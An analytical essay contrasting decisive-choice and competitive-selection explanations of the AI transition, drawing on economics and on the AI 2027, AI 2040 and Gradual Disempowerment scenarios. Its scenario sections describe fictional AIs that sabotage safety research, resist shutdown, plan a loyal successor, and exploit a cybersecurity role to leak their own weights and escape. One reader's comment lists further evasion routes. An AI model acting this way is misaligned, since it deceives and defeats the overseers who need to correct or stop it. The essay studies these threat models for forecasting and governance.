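# Decisive Choices or Competitive Selection: Two Ways of Modelling the AI Transition

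## Two ways of explaining how the AI transition turns out

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems come to do most of the work, research and decision-making that people do now. Forecasters, economists and AI researchers disagree about what drives it and where it ends. In some accounts, the outcome depends on a few choices, such as a committee's vote, a treaty between governments or a company's decision to pause its research. In others, companies and armies hand one task after another to AI because those that do gain on those that don't, and the outcome builds up from these handovers without anyone choosing it.

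A hypothetical freight company in the 2030s still has a board, a chief executive and offices, but no human effectively runs it. AI systems set its prices, route its lorries, negotiate with its suppliers and write the papers its directors read. No one on the staff understands the business well enough to take back control.

One history of this company centres on a meeting where the chief executive proposes giving an AI system authority over all operations. Eight directors split evenly, and the ninth, undecided until that morning, votes yes. With a different ninth director, people would still be running the company.

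In another history, a company hands work to AI one step at a time, without any such meeting. A depot manager lets an AI system answer complaints because the queue is too long. The pricing team stops checking the system's quotes because a rival now changes its prices every hour. The finance team then hands over work too, followed by purchasing. Each step saves money and looks easy to undo, and companies that keep people in these jobs charge more and lose customers. After a thousand steps, the directors still vote, but they choose from options listed by an AI system, using figures that only AI systems can check.

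The meeting belongs to a decision-centred account, an explanation or scenario in which the outcome depends on a few identifiable choices by named actors. Scenario writers often build such an account around a branch point, where the ending depends on one choice. AI 2027, a scenario from 2025, splits in two at a committee's vote. The thousand steps belong to a selection account, in which the outcome comes from competition favouring some practices over others, whoever the actors are. Each step is a delegation, in which a person hands a task or decision to an AI system. Selection pressure is the advantage in survival, growth or imitation that a practice gives those who adopt it. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by the researcher Guive Assadi, uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

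People make decisions in both histories of the freight company. The accounts differ over how much the outcome would change if the decisions did.

### Three questions to ask of any case

The replacement question is whether another person in the same post would have chosen differently. If nine out of ten plausible candidates for the ninth director's seat would also have voted yes, given the same papers and the same worried shareholders, it hardly mattered who cast the vote.

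The substitution question is whether a competitor would have produced the same result if the choice had gone the other way, and how soon. A no vote keeps people in charge of one company. If a rival then delegates everything and takes that company's customers within three years, the freight industry ends up much as it would have after a yes vote. The answer can therefore depend on whether one is explaining what happened to the company or to the industry.

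Such estimates are rough, as the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows. Researchers concerned with the safety of advanced AI developed this training method, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its later behaviour, and it also turned out to make AI products more useful. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, suggested that if nobody had invested in safety research, there would have been a delay of perhaps two years until the market demanded a solution and other researchers found one. This is an informed guess that nobody can check by rerunning history.

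The final question is persistence, or how long the difference made by the choice lasted. A choice can be important even if that difference was brief. A two-year delay may have no lasting effect, or it may give legislators just enough time to pass a law.

### How selection works without a chooser

Economists have long had a model of how order can arise without anyone intending it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where the traffic will soon be, although no traveller planned it and those still moving are just lucky. If the petrol stations move to another road, some stranded travellers can start again and the pattern of traffic changes, even though no traveller has changed route.

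Alchian argued that realised profit keeps a company alive whatever its managers believed or wanted, and that the company only has to do better than its actual competitors. Through this process, called differential survival, companies with a helpful practice last and grow while the others shrink, so the practice becomes common even if no company ever changes its ways.

Practices also spread by imitation. Managers who can't work out the best course copy what successful companies seem to have in common. They also copy because a conventional mistake is easier to excuse than an original one. Alchian noted that imperfect copies are sometimes improvements, which others then copy.

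People can also see the loss coming and act first. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection" and gives the example of aircraft design, where engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building a plane and watching it crash. Directors do something similar when they hand pricing to an AI system after studying what happened to slower rivals. Their decision is deliberate, but they may be one of fifty boards in the industry that responded to the same threat in the same way.

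### How fast selection works

Some arithmetic shows how much time differential survival needs. Let p be the share of an industry's output that comes from companies with a given practice. The odds, p/(1 − p), are the amount of adopters' output for each unit of everyone else's. If adopters outgrow the others at a continuous rate s per year, the odds multiply by e^s each year. Their natural logarithm, the log-odds, therefore rises by s each year:

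ln[p(t)/(1 − p(t))] = ln[p(0)/(1 − p(0))] + st

The log-odds of a share are −4.595 at 1% and +4.595 at 99%. The difference is 9.19, so growing from 1% to 99% takes 9.19/s years.

| Growth advantage s, per year | Yearly rise in the odds | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 48 | 184 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 4.8 | 18 |
| 2 | 639% | 1.2 | 4.6 |

Weak selection is slow. Most managers would be very happy to outgrow their competitors by 5% a year, but a practice with that advantage takes almost 50 years to grow from 1% of an industry to 10%, and few advantages last that long. Assadi observes that in recent history, technology has changed too quickly for the practices best suited to one stage to take over before the next stage begins.

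Imitation can be much faster, because a company can copy a practice in a few months without anyone going bankrupt. If companies meet at random and non-adopters copy the adopters they meet at a rate c, the share of adopters follows the same S-shaped curve, with s + c in place of s. An adoption curve alone gives only the sum s + c, so separating growth from copying requires other evidence.

The US Census Bureau's business survey provides some data on AI use. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The bureau then broadened its question from the use of AI in producing goods or services to its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so the later figures form a separate series. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 17% to 20% for December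 2025 to May 2026. A chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, shows a rise from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the end of September 2026. In each series the log-odds rise by about 0.5 a year, a rate at which a practice goes from 1% to 99% in about 18 years.

Hardly any of this can come from AI users outgrowing everyone else. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms already use AI, far more than in the Census Bureau's survey, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. For the next three years, the executives predicted an average gain in output of 0.8%. Even if all of that gain were a lead over non-adopters, which is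 a generous assumption, s would be about 0.0027 a year, and growth alone would take about 3,500 years to carry AI from 1% to 99%.

So companies are mostly adopting AI because others have, or because they expect it to be profitable later. About 9% of American firms said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve found that adoption had matched these plans by the end of June. Adoption of this kind spreads quickly, but it depends on expectations, which disappointing results or a new law could change. A company that has already lost its customers cannot undo that by changing its expectations.

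AI might also raise s itself. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on whether people can steer history, notes that markets today leave companies some slack to pursue their owners' values as well as profits. This is partly because competitors can't easily expand to replace them, and partly because the people running those competitors have consciences too. AI-led competitors might have neither limit, which would make selection harsher. The essay also allows that AI could instead improve foresight and coordination enough to make deliberate steering easier.

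### Choice and constraint at different scales

Scholars of technology argued over a version of this problem for decades. Some writers of the 1960s to 1980s described technology as a force that had its own direction and carried people along. The constructivists who followed studied particular inventions closely and found dead ends, people with rival ideas, and designs that could have turned out differently. Many of them came to use the term "technological determinism" only dismissively. In a 2015 article, Dafoe argued that determinist and constructivist findings could both be valid, depending mainly on the scale of analysis.

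Someone who follows a few engineers for a few years will see personalities, arguments and accidents, but over centuries transport has become faster, materials have become stronger and complex societies have replaced simple ones, whoever was in charge. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe compared this to the study of water, where wind and thrown stones explain the ripples on a surface and the moon explains the tide. Experts on ripples would be wrong to dismiss the moon's pull because they had never seen it, though they could fairly ask how it works.

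Dafoe explains history through a mechanism called military–economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition hold societies and their technologies to a narrow set of paths. A group can ignore a new technology until another group uses it to gain an advantage. The rest must then adopt it or lose resources to that group. Small and local choices can escape this pressure for a while. But a way of living needs resources to spread and last, which brings it into economic competition, and eventually it also needs to be defended.

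Japan is the main example. In Dafoe's account, its Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the craft was forgotten. The arrangement lasted roughly 200 years, partly because the sea protected Japan. In 1853 an American squadron of steamships arrived to demand trade, and after about 15 years of upheaval a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. The rulers' choice does well on the question of persistence, but when it ended depended on when a stronger power chose to come.

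Competitive selection does not explain every outcome. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined considerably in the modern era. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, at an apparent cost to their economies, and that political constitutions and religions that are not obviously the most competitive have kept features for centuries. Constructivists also object on moral grounds that people who hear that a technology is inevitable stop imagining alternatives. Dafoe replies that anyone who hopes to change history should know where structural forces will resist change, so they can direct their effort where its effects will last.

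The accounts can also be combined, with competition narrowing the options and people choosing among those that remain. In the freight industry, competition might rule out pricing by hand but leave open who can overrule the pricing system and whether anyone keeps a record of what it does. Alchian's model allows for this, since competition can only select among practices that somebody tries. A choice can also change what competition rewards, as moving the petrol does. If a law made directors personally liable for decisions they could not explain, full delegation would become a disadvantage. Dafoe gives competition a lot of weight, but holds that in crises a great deal depends on the ideas and character of the people making the decisions, and gave this as a reason for going to work at DeepMind.

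### What evidence would count

A decision-centred account gains support when people in the same post, facing the same facts, choose differently. The support is stronger if competitors who could have produced the same result hold back for years, and if the effect of the choice outlasts the person who made it. The best evidence for a selection account is convergence, where organisations with different leaders and values arrive at the same practice, and those that refuse either shrink or give in. When one organisation abandons the practice, others make up the difference and the total amount of it barely changes. If a practice spreads in five years while giving little advantage in growth, it spread by copying, and the remaining question is whether fear of competitors or fashion drove the copying.

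Some evidence is weaker than it looks. The minutes of a vote show that a choice was made, but they don't answer any of the three questions. Managers' own explanations don't settle much either. Alchian imagines a case where wages rise and every business owner denies having adjusted the workforce. The industry's average amount of labour per unit of capital still falls, because firms that already used less labour for their capital now have lower costs than their competitors and survive more often.

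Survival also doesn't prove that a practice was any good, because a practice can survive by luck alone. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is level with the other again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

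A selection account can also be so general that any outcome fits it. The political scientist Samuel Bagg thinks Darwinian principles quite likely apply to societies in some form, but denies that social scientists must therefore change how they work. To explain a particular case by selection, one has to name the practice, the competitors and the disadvantage of refusing it, and give a rough date by which the holdouts should be losing.

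## AI 2027 and AI 2040: scenarios that turn on a few decisions

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about how AI might develop from 2025 to 2030. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read it. The story splits at a committee's vote into two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone and another in which people settle the solar system.

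In July 2026 the same group published AI 2040: Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. AI 2027 is a forecast and AI 2040 a recommendation, but in both, a few choices by companies and governments determine the outcome.

### How AI 2027 reaches its vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026, with a model called Agent-1, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace a year later. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make about a year's worth of progress every week. Chinese spies have stolen Agent-2 for DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, which is two months behind.

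Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain could check its honesty only in a few areas. OpenBrain expects Agent-4 to help design a successor, Agent-5, that follows the company's rules, but Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead.

In September, an older OpenBrain model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety problems, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. The safety researchers circulate a memo and ask the company to shelve Agent-4. Its leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind.

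In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause. The White House, which already worries that OpenBrain is too powerful, expands its contract with the company and sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. The chief executive proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the work continue at almost full speed.

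In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, while in the slowdown ending it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The decision changes if two of the ten members switch sides.

### What follows from two changed votes

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| After the vote | Quick fixes make the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 stays in use | OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing memories, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts them down |
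| Next models | Agent-5, built to protect Agent-4 | The "Safer" series, which starts with a model that reasons in readable English |
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Treaty with China | 2029, a sham that the misaligned AIs of both countries arrange | July 2028, negotiated by an aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one |
| Result | AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone | People spread into space under a world government that the United States controls |

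The slowdown delays superintelligence by only about four months but saves humanity from extinction, which is as persistent an effect as any choice could have.

The replacement question is harder to answer, because Kokotajlo and colleagues describe none of the ten committee members. They attribute the vote to slow down to immense public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment. But the leak and the public anger come before the story splits, so the same pressure exists in the race ending, where it doesn't produce a vote to slow down. Replacing two members would have been enough to change the result, but only because Kokotajlo and colleagues made the vote that close.

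The vote also depends on luck earlier in the story. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case there would have been no memo to leak and no committee vote.

On the substitution question, the slowdown needs a second decision to succeed. The first replacement model, Safer-1, speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up. DeepCent's own model is also misaligned, but DeepCent can't slow down without falling behind. The President saves OpenBrain's lead by using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry. He effectively shuts down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's supply rises from 20% to 50%. If the committee had slowed down and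 the President had done nothing, a Chinese AI might have ended human control some months later.

### The same events as a case of selection

Long before the vote, OpenBrain has handed over much of its management to AI. In mid-2027 most of its staff can no longer contribute usefully to research. Agent-3 suggests how to divide up the company's resources and how to handle the government. Managers are sceptical at first, but they defer to it more as its short-term advice proves good. By September Agent-4 has significant control over daily operations. It also runs the company's cybersecurity, because it is the best hacker available and Chinese spies are trying to get in. AI 2027 compares OpenBrain's human staff to a board of directors. Their position is much like that of the freight company's directors, who still vote but no longer understand the business.

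Competition explains most of these events in AI 2027, and the committee votes on none of them. OpenBrain's security team mostly can't introduce measures that would slow research. Opponents of the safety researchers argue in September, and again before the committee in October, that DeepCent is two months behind. After the race vote, rivals who use Agent-5 outperform some officials who refuse to, which is differential survival with influence at stake instead of profit.

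The similarities between the endings are the best evidence for a selection reading. In both, AI systems advise the President, direct the building of robot factories, design weapons, manage job losses and negotiate with China. In the slowdown ending, some safety researchers beg for more time before Safer-4, because they will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is so close. A month later, both countries are "handing off increasing trust to their AIs" because of the arms race. The committee's vote decides which AI receives this power, but competition ensures that some AI will receive it either way.

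The vote may come too late to decide even that. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last plausible chance of human control in December 2027, two months after the vote. But people can stop Agent-4 only if their order works, and Agent-4 runs the security systems they would rely on. One reader objected that it could have planted a backdoor in the network, let a competitor steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or helped the committee members who wanted to continue. Kokotajlo replied that Agent-4 might be far better at research than at office politics, and that the committee might have cut off its shared memory before it could react. The reader asked how anyone could prepare to do that without the AI in charge of cybersecurity knowing. Kokotajlo called this the best objection the team had received.

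He later conceded the point in his comments on a follow-up scenario, where he listed as a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. The vote therefore decides the outcome only if we assume that an earlier delegation, which nobody voted on, did no harm.

### Why there are two endings

The authors wrote the race ending first. They started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and threw away many drafts before they had a story they found plausible. Then they went back to the branch point and asked what would most likely leave people in control. They don't recommend everything that happens in either branch, though they think slowing down is better than racing.

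This order limits what the branch point can show about history. To write a hopeful ending from the same premises, the team needed something it could change in October 2027 without rewriting the previous two years. It could easily change a close vote, but not the pressure that led OpenBrain to put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, because that pressure runs through the whole story. The two endings show that the team could imagine the committee going either way, but they do not show that outcomes this large usually depend on a committee. The team also drew on tabletop exercises, in which role-players take turns choosing moves, and this format may also favour decisions.

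### When three companies are almost level

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, AI Futures Project's 2026 follow-up, changes two assumptions. Agent-4 now resists being shut down, and OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, one month behind it.

Agent-4 uses its role in OpenBrain's cybersecurity to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. DeepCent already has that copy when the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. DeepCent soon freezes its copy too, but by then Agent-4 has sent its weights to computers around the world. In November it publishes them, and more than a dozen governments start using it. A month later, Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI jointly negotiate a settlement that gives the two AIs three quarters of outer space and leaves people the Earth and the remaining quarter.

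The shutdown order is the counterpart of the slowdown vote. It still helps, because it deprives Agent-4 of OpenBrain's computers, but it can no longer get rid of Agent-4. Agent-4 had control over cybersecurity, so it already had a way to escape before the President was asked to choose.

Close rivals also limit what one company can achieve by being careful. If OpenBrain paused for two months, NeuroMorph or Elaris would take the lead. But one company's recklessness also does less damage when others are close behind. Elaris has a mostly aligned model, so the President can sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris and still compete with China. The author, who is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, expects that having more companies at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one will solve alignment.

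Competition even produces some caution in this scenario. NeuroMorph releases a model early because it needs customers and investment, and a software update by that model leads to the deaths of four hospital patients. The deaths make the public and the government more ready to act when the memo about Agent-4 leaks.

One detail fits a selection account especially well. OpenBrain starts letting its model reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that carry more information than words but that people can't read. NeuroMorph quickly copies it. Elaris, which values its reputation for reliability, refuses because it couldn't monitor such a model. It falls further behind, and within a few months it adopts neuralese too, using NeuroMorph's research to make the method safer. Three companies with different priorities end up with the same practice. Since this is fiction, it shows what the author found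 plausible, not what real companies would do.

The story ends much like the slowdown ending of AI 2027, with a treaty enforced by a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. This surprised the author, who had first tried two other endings and run into problems with both. The resemblance is only weak evidence that very different choices lead to the same outcome, because the author took Consensus-1 from AI 2027.

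### AI 2040: a plan with decisions built in

The AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Axios reported that the researchers believe people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The plan therefore promises only a delay, even though it asks more of governments than almost any other.

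Recommendations focus on decisions because they need readers who can carry them out. A president can propose a treaty but can't do much with the advice that market pressures should be weaker. Plan A's focus on a treaty is therefore not evidence that the AI transition will depend on one. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan's authors individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

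Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some text to the new plan, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan assumes that the American government makes only good choices, while every other government behaves as it normally would and tries to thwart the United States when it has a reason to. After several alarming advances, American leaders realise that they can't control AI while the race continues, and that China would overtake them if they slowed down alone. In 2029 the two countries make a deal.

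The two governments begin by tracking the chips. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors can follow each new chip to a licensed buyer. Sales records and the size of data centres reveal where most existing chips are. By the scenario's estimate, the governments could find 98.5% of them. Those chips go to data centres that both countries can audit.

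In the early 2030s the companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the companies stop at roughly the level of the greatest human experts. Millions or even billions of these AIs then work on alignment, inside data centres built to keep them from escaping. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident in the result, governments hand AI what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". AI would have the final say over nuclear weapons, for example, and could refuse an order to launch them during a coup. Human leaders would still decide everyday policy.

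### How Plan A changes what competition rewards

China accepts the deal partly because it shares American fears and partly because it is losing, which makes an enforced tie attractive. Each side assumes that the other will cheat as much as it can, so the plan doesn't depend on a decade of good faith. By the scenario's calculations, if China hid 1.5% of its chips and used them to train a dangerous military AI, it would still need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

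The treaty changes the answer to the substitution question. In AI 2027, a careful company has to fear a rival two months behind. Under Plan A, the rival works under the same ceiling, and its inspectors can see that nobody else is breaking it. AI companies also have less reason to adopt unreadable reasoning, since a faster model would only bring them to the ceiling sooner. In Alchian's terms, the treaty changes the conditions that determine which companies survive.

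The plan applies the same idea to economic growth. Alexander imagines an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. The ratio of the American economy to China's would grow by a factor of 2.5/2, or 1.25, each year, and by a factor of 1.25^10, or about nine, over ten years. That corresponds to a growth advantage s of only 0.22 a year, the natural logarithm of 1.25. To prevent a new arms race, the governments confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them can monitor. Other countries receive data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

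Most work still passes to AI in the meantime. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and a dividend paid to every citizen replaces lost wages. The treaty limits how capable the AIs become, but companies keep delegating work to them within that limit. Hardly anyone's labour is needed by the time governments hand over sovereignty. In Plan A, that last handover is a public decision, but competition has already brought about most of the earlier ones.

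How long the deal would last is uncertain. Alexander notes that the New START nuclear treaty expired in 2026 and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. Friedman reports AI 2040's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A deal signed in 2029 would therefore face almost even odds of serious trouble before the handover. This is also why AI 2040 favors using the time quickly over pausing for as long as possible.

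### Objections to Plan A

The AI Futures Project paid a consultant to criticise its drafts and asked for the remaining objections to be published alongside the plan. One objection was that the plan treats a race between America and China as natural. The critic expects that, well before superintelligence, AI will cause so much trouble inside both countries that their leaders will become cautious on their own. Each American party would fear that the other will control the technology, and Chinese leaders would fear losing control of the population. Even at the height of the Cold War, domestic conflicts kept the United States from racing as hard as it could have. Governments may start to race if experts keep telling them that they are already in one.

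Alexander's account contains a partial answer, which is that planning for hostility is safer because a deal that works between enemies would also work between governments that trust each other somewhat. Planning for hostility could still encourage it, and leaders who mainly feared their own voters might see the inspections as less urgent. The critic would build the treaty on domestic regulation in each country, partly because a deal imposed from the top could help leaders consolidate power at home. The plan mentions a version that puts domestic measures first, but only as an aside. According to a column by the company Timewell (2026), the team published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026.

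A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project announcement thought domestic politics might lead to a different outcome. If voters dislike AI companies and politicians compete to look tough on them, the government might take the companies over. Laws and precedents for this exist, and the reader doubted that any government that took superintelligence seriously would leave it in private hands. In that case the selection would happen through political competition, and the candidate with the simplest popular answer would win.

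The critic also found the handover far too abrupt. In the plan, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039 and AI takes over in 2040. Even if experts were confident, most people couldn't understand and consent to such a change in two years. Internationally coordinated regulators would have to run it, but the critic thought the citizens of each country should decide how much influence AI has there. The critic advised removing every date after the deal.

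Alexander defends the handover by arguing that delay is also risky, because treaties break and people start wars. He is more flexible about the timing of what follows. He writes that the AIs start building superintelligence soon after the handover only "for narrative flow", and that they should have until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe. But this gives the extra time to AIs that already have the final say, whereas the critic wanted citizens to have it before the handover.

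The critic's last objection concerns speed. AI's effects on the world have lagged far behind its test scores, and the critic expects the AI industry to gain power gradually over 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo wrote that he was sympathetic to the criticisms in general but denied that the team had uncritically accepted a sudden jump in capabilities. He pointed to his forecasts since 2021, to AI revenues that had grown faster than AI 2027 predicted, and to AI companies' use of AI in their own research, which he considers the most important effect. This disagreement matters for choosing between the two kinds of account, because a vote or treaty at the right moment can decide everything if a lead of a few months can, but there may be no such moment if power builds up over 20 years.

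Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy requires. Alexander anticipates this objection, arguing that big political changes happen in crises, when governments adopt whatever plausible plan is ready. On this view, Plan A could be useful even if it is unlikely to happen. The plan would still need a crisis that produced the right kind of president.

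A discovery could also defeat the plan without anyone breaking the deal. Controlling chips works only while dangerous AI requires a great many of them. Alexander accepts that once researchers can train such a model on university hardware, no deal of this kind will hold. In the discussion of the plan at the AI Futures Project, one reader therefore wanted to stop researchers from sharing any new algorithms. One of the plan's authors answered that it already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. The author also said that Plan S, an alternative that some supporters hope would gain more than 25 years, might be better than Plan A.

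## Gradual Disempowerment: a scenario with no deciding moment

In AI 2027, humanity's survival depends on how two committee members vote. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their future without any such vote, and without an AI that plots against them. Companies, governments and audiences replace people with AI in one role after another because the AI is cheaper or better. With each replacement, people lose a little influence over the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could become irreversible and might end in human extinction, even if each AI system successfully pursues the goals its users specify.

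### Why institutions serve people now

Markets and governments give people much of what they want, though far from all of it. This is partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as explicit forms of control. People also have implicit control, because institutions can't run without human work and thought and therefore can't neglect human needs for long.

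A customer can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and the customer has money to pay for it because an employer needs the customer's work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. An economy that stopped feeding people would lose both its workers and its customers.

Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, need less from their citizens. Their rulers can keep power by sharing the money with the elite and the army. Kulveit and colleagues treat these states as a mild preview of a state that runs on AI. Culture has depended on people too, because a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them.

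Explicit control rests partly on implicit control. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a government has more reason to respect an election if it needs the voters to pay taxes and serve in the army. Every economy and state so far has needed people, so this protection is easy to overlook.

### Four reasons to hand work to AI

Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons why companies would replace people. The first is competition, since a company that insists on close human oversight will be slower than one that doesn't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the early winners may be people with AI assistants. Such teams could outcompete people working alone even if the AI distorts their judgement. AI is also easier to scale. An accountant needs years of training, but a company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing power.

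A third reason is that the law requires employers to pay their staff a minimum wage, provide safe conditions and make social security contributions, but imposes few such obligations for AI systems. Finally, people and companies stop investing in skills that they expect AI to make worthless. If students avoid translation because they expect AI to take it over, publishers will later struggle to find human translators and will use AI even where they would have preferred a person.

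Some of these reasons leave more room for choice than others. A legislature could tax AI work as heavily as it taxes wages, which would remove much of the legal advantage without changing the technology. Disinvestment depends on expectations, as most business adoption of AI does today, and expectations can change. Competition is the hardest of the four for any one country to remove, because its companies and army also have rivals abroad.

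### How one loss leads to the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can spread harmful influence to one another as well as keep each other in check. Governments can regulate companies and public opinion can restrain governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and each success would make them richer and more influential. Meanwhile, AI would produce more of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape what people want.

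Using one institution to repair another can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their work or taxes. The citizens' dividend in AI 2040's Plan A would have this weakness.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are producing more elaborate art than ever but have little influence over the states that surround them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't secure even the basics. AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and supply chains for human goods shut down because too few people have money to buy them.

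### Three earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI learns by trial and error, so it becomes better at goals that people can easily measure than at the ones they care about. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might suppress complaints and hide its own failures. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers trick them into believing that their money is changing the world. For a while people notice such failures and choose better measures, but eventually the system becomes too complex for them to correct. Christiano doubted that there would be a single point at which everyone agreed things had gone wrong.

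The second part of Christiano's story ends more suddenly. Training might also produce AIs that seek influence for themselves and behave well as long as doing so gains them more influence. Once society depended on these AIs too heavily to recover if many of them failed together, a war or cyberattack could set off a rapid collapse. A gradual process can therefore lead to an abrupt event, and a historian who studied only the last week might blame the wrong decision.

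Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, shifted attention from the AIs to the competition between their owners. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), companies adopt software that automates management. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other, because people are too slow. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The web sells people cheap goods for years, but eventually uses up the farmland, drinking water or oxygen that people need but machines don't.

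Critch wrote three versions, which all end the same way. In one, managers lose their jobs first. In another, engineers do. In the third, banks and regulators try to keep up. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If someone wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter who is in front.

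In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that natural selection also acts on AIs. AIs differ, companies copy the successful ones, and the copies inherit their traits. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so it may make more money and spread. Hendrycks expected this process to favour AIs that deceive people and seek power, even if no company wanted such an AI. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people can lose influence even to AIs that have no ambitions.

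### One company's handovers

A hypothetical cement company could join a production web through five handovers.

| Handover | Why it makes sense | What it would take to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts work schedules and managers approve them | It saves hours of paperwork | Managers draft the schedules again |
| AI assigns work and settles disputes between staff | Staff get answers in minutes | The company hires a few managers |
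| AI negotiates with the AIs of suppliers and builders | Rivals close deals in seconds | The company gives up customers who won't wait for a person |
| The board stops its monthly reviews of the AI's decisions | The reviews hold up contracts | Directors spend months learning how the business now works |
| AI rebuilds the plants for robots and picks its own replacement | Costs fall sharply | The company rebuilds its plants and trains a new workforce |

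The directors keep all their original legal powers and never meet to choose between people and AI. They could undo the first handover in a week, but by the fifth, the company would go bankrupt before it could undo all five. The board lost control at some point in between, when the company could no longer afford to reverse the handovers.

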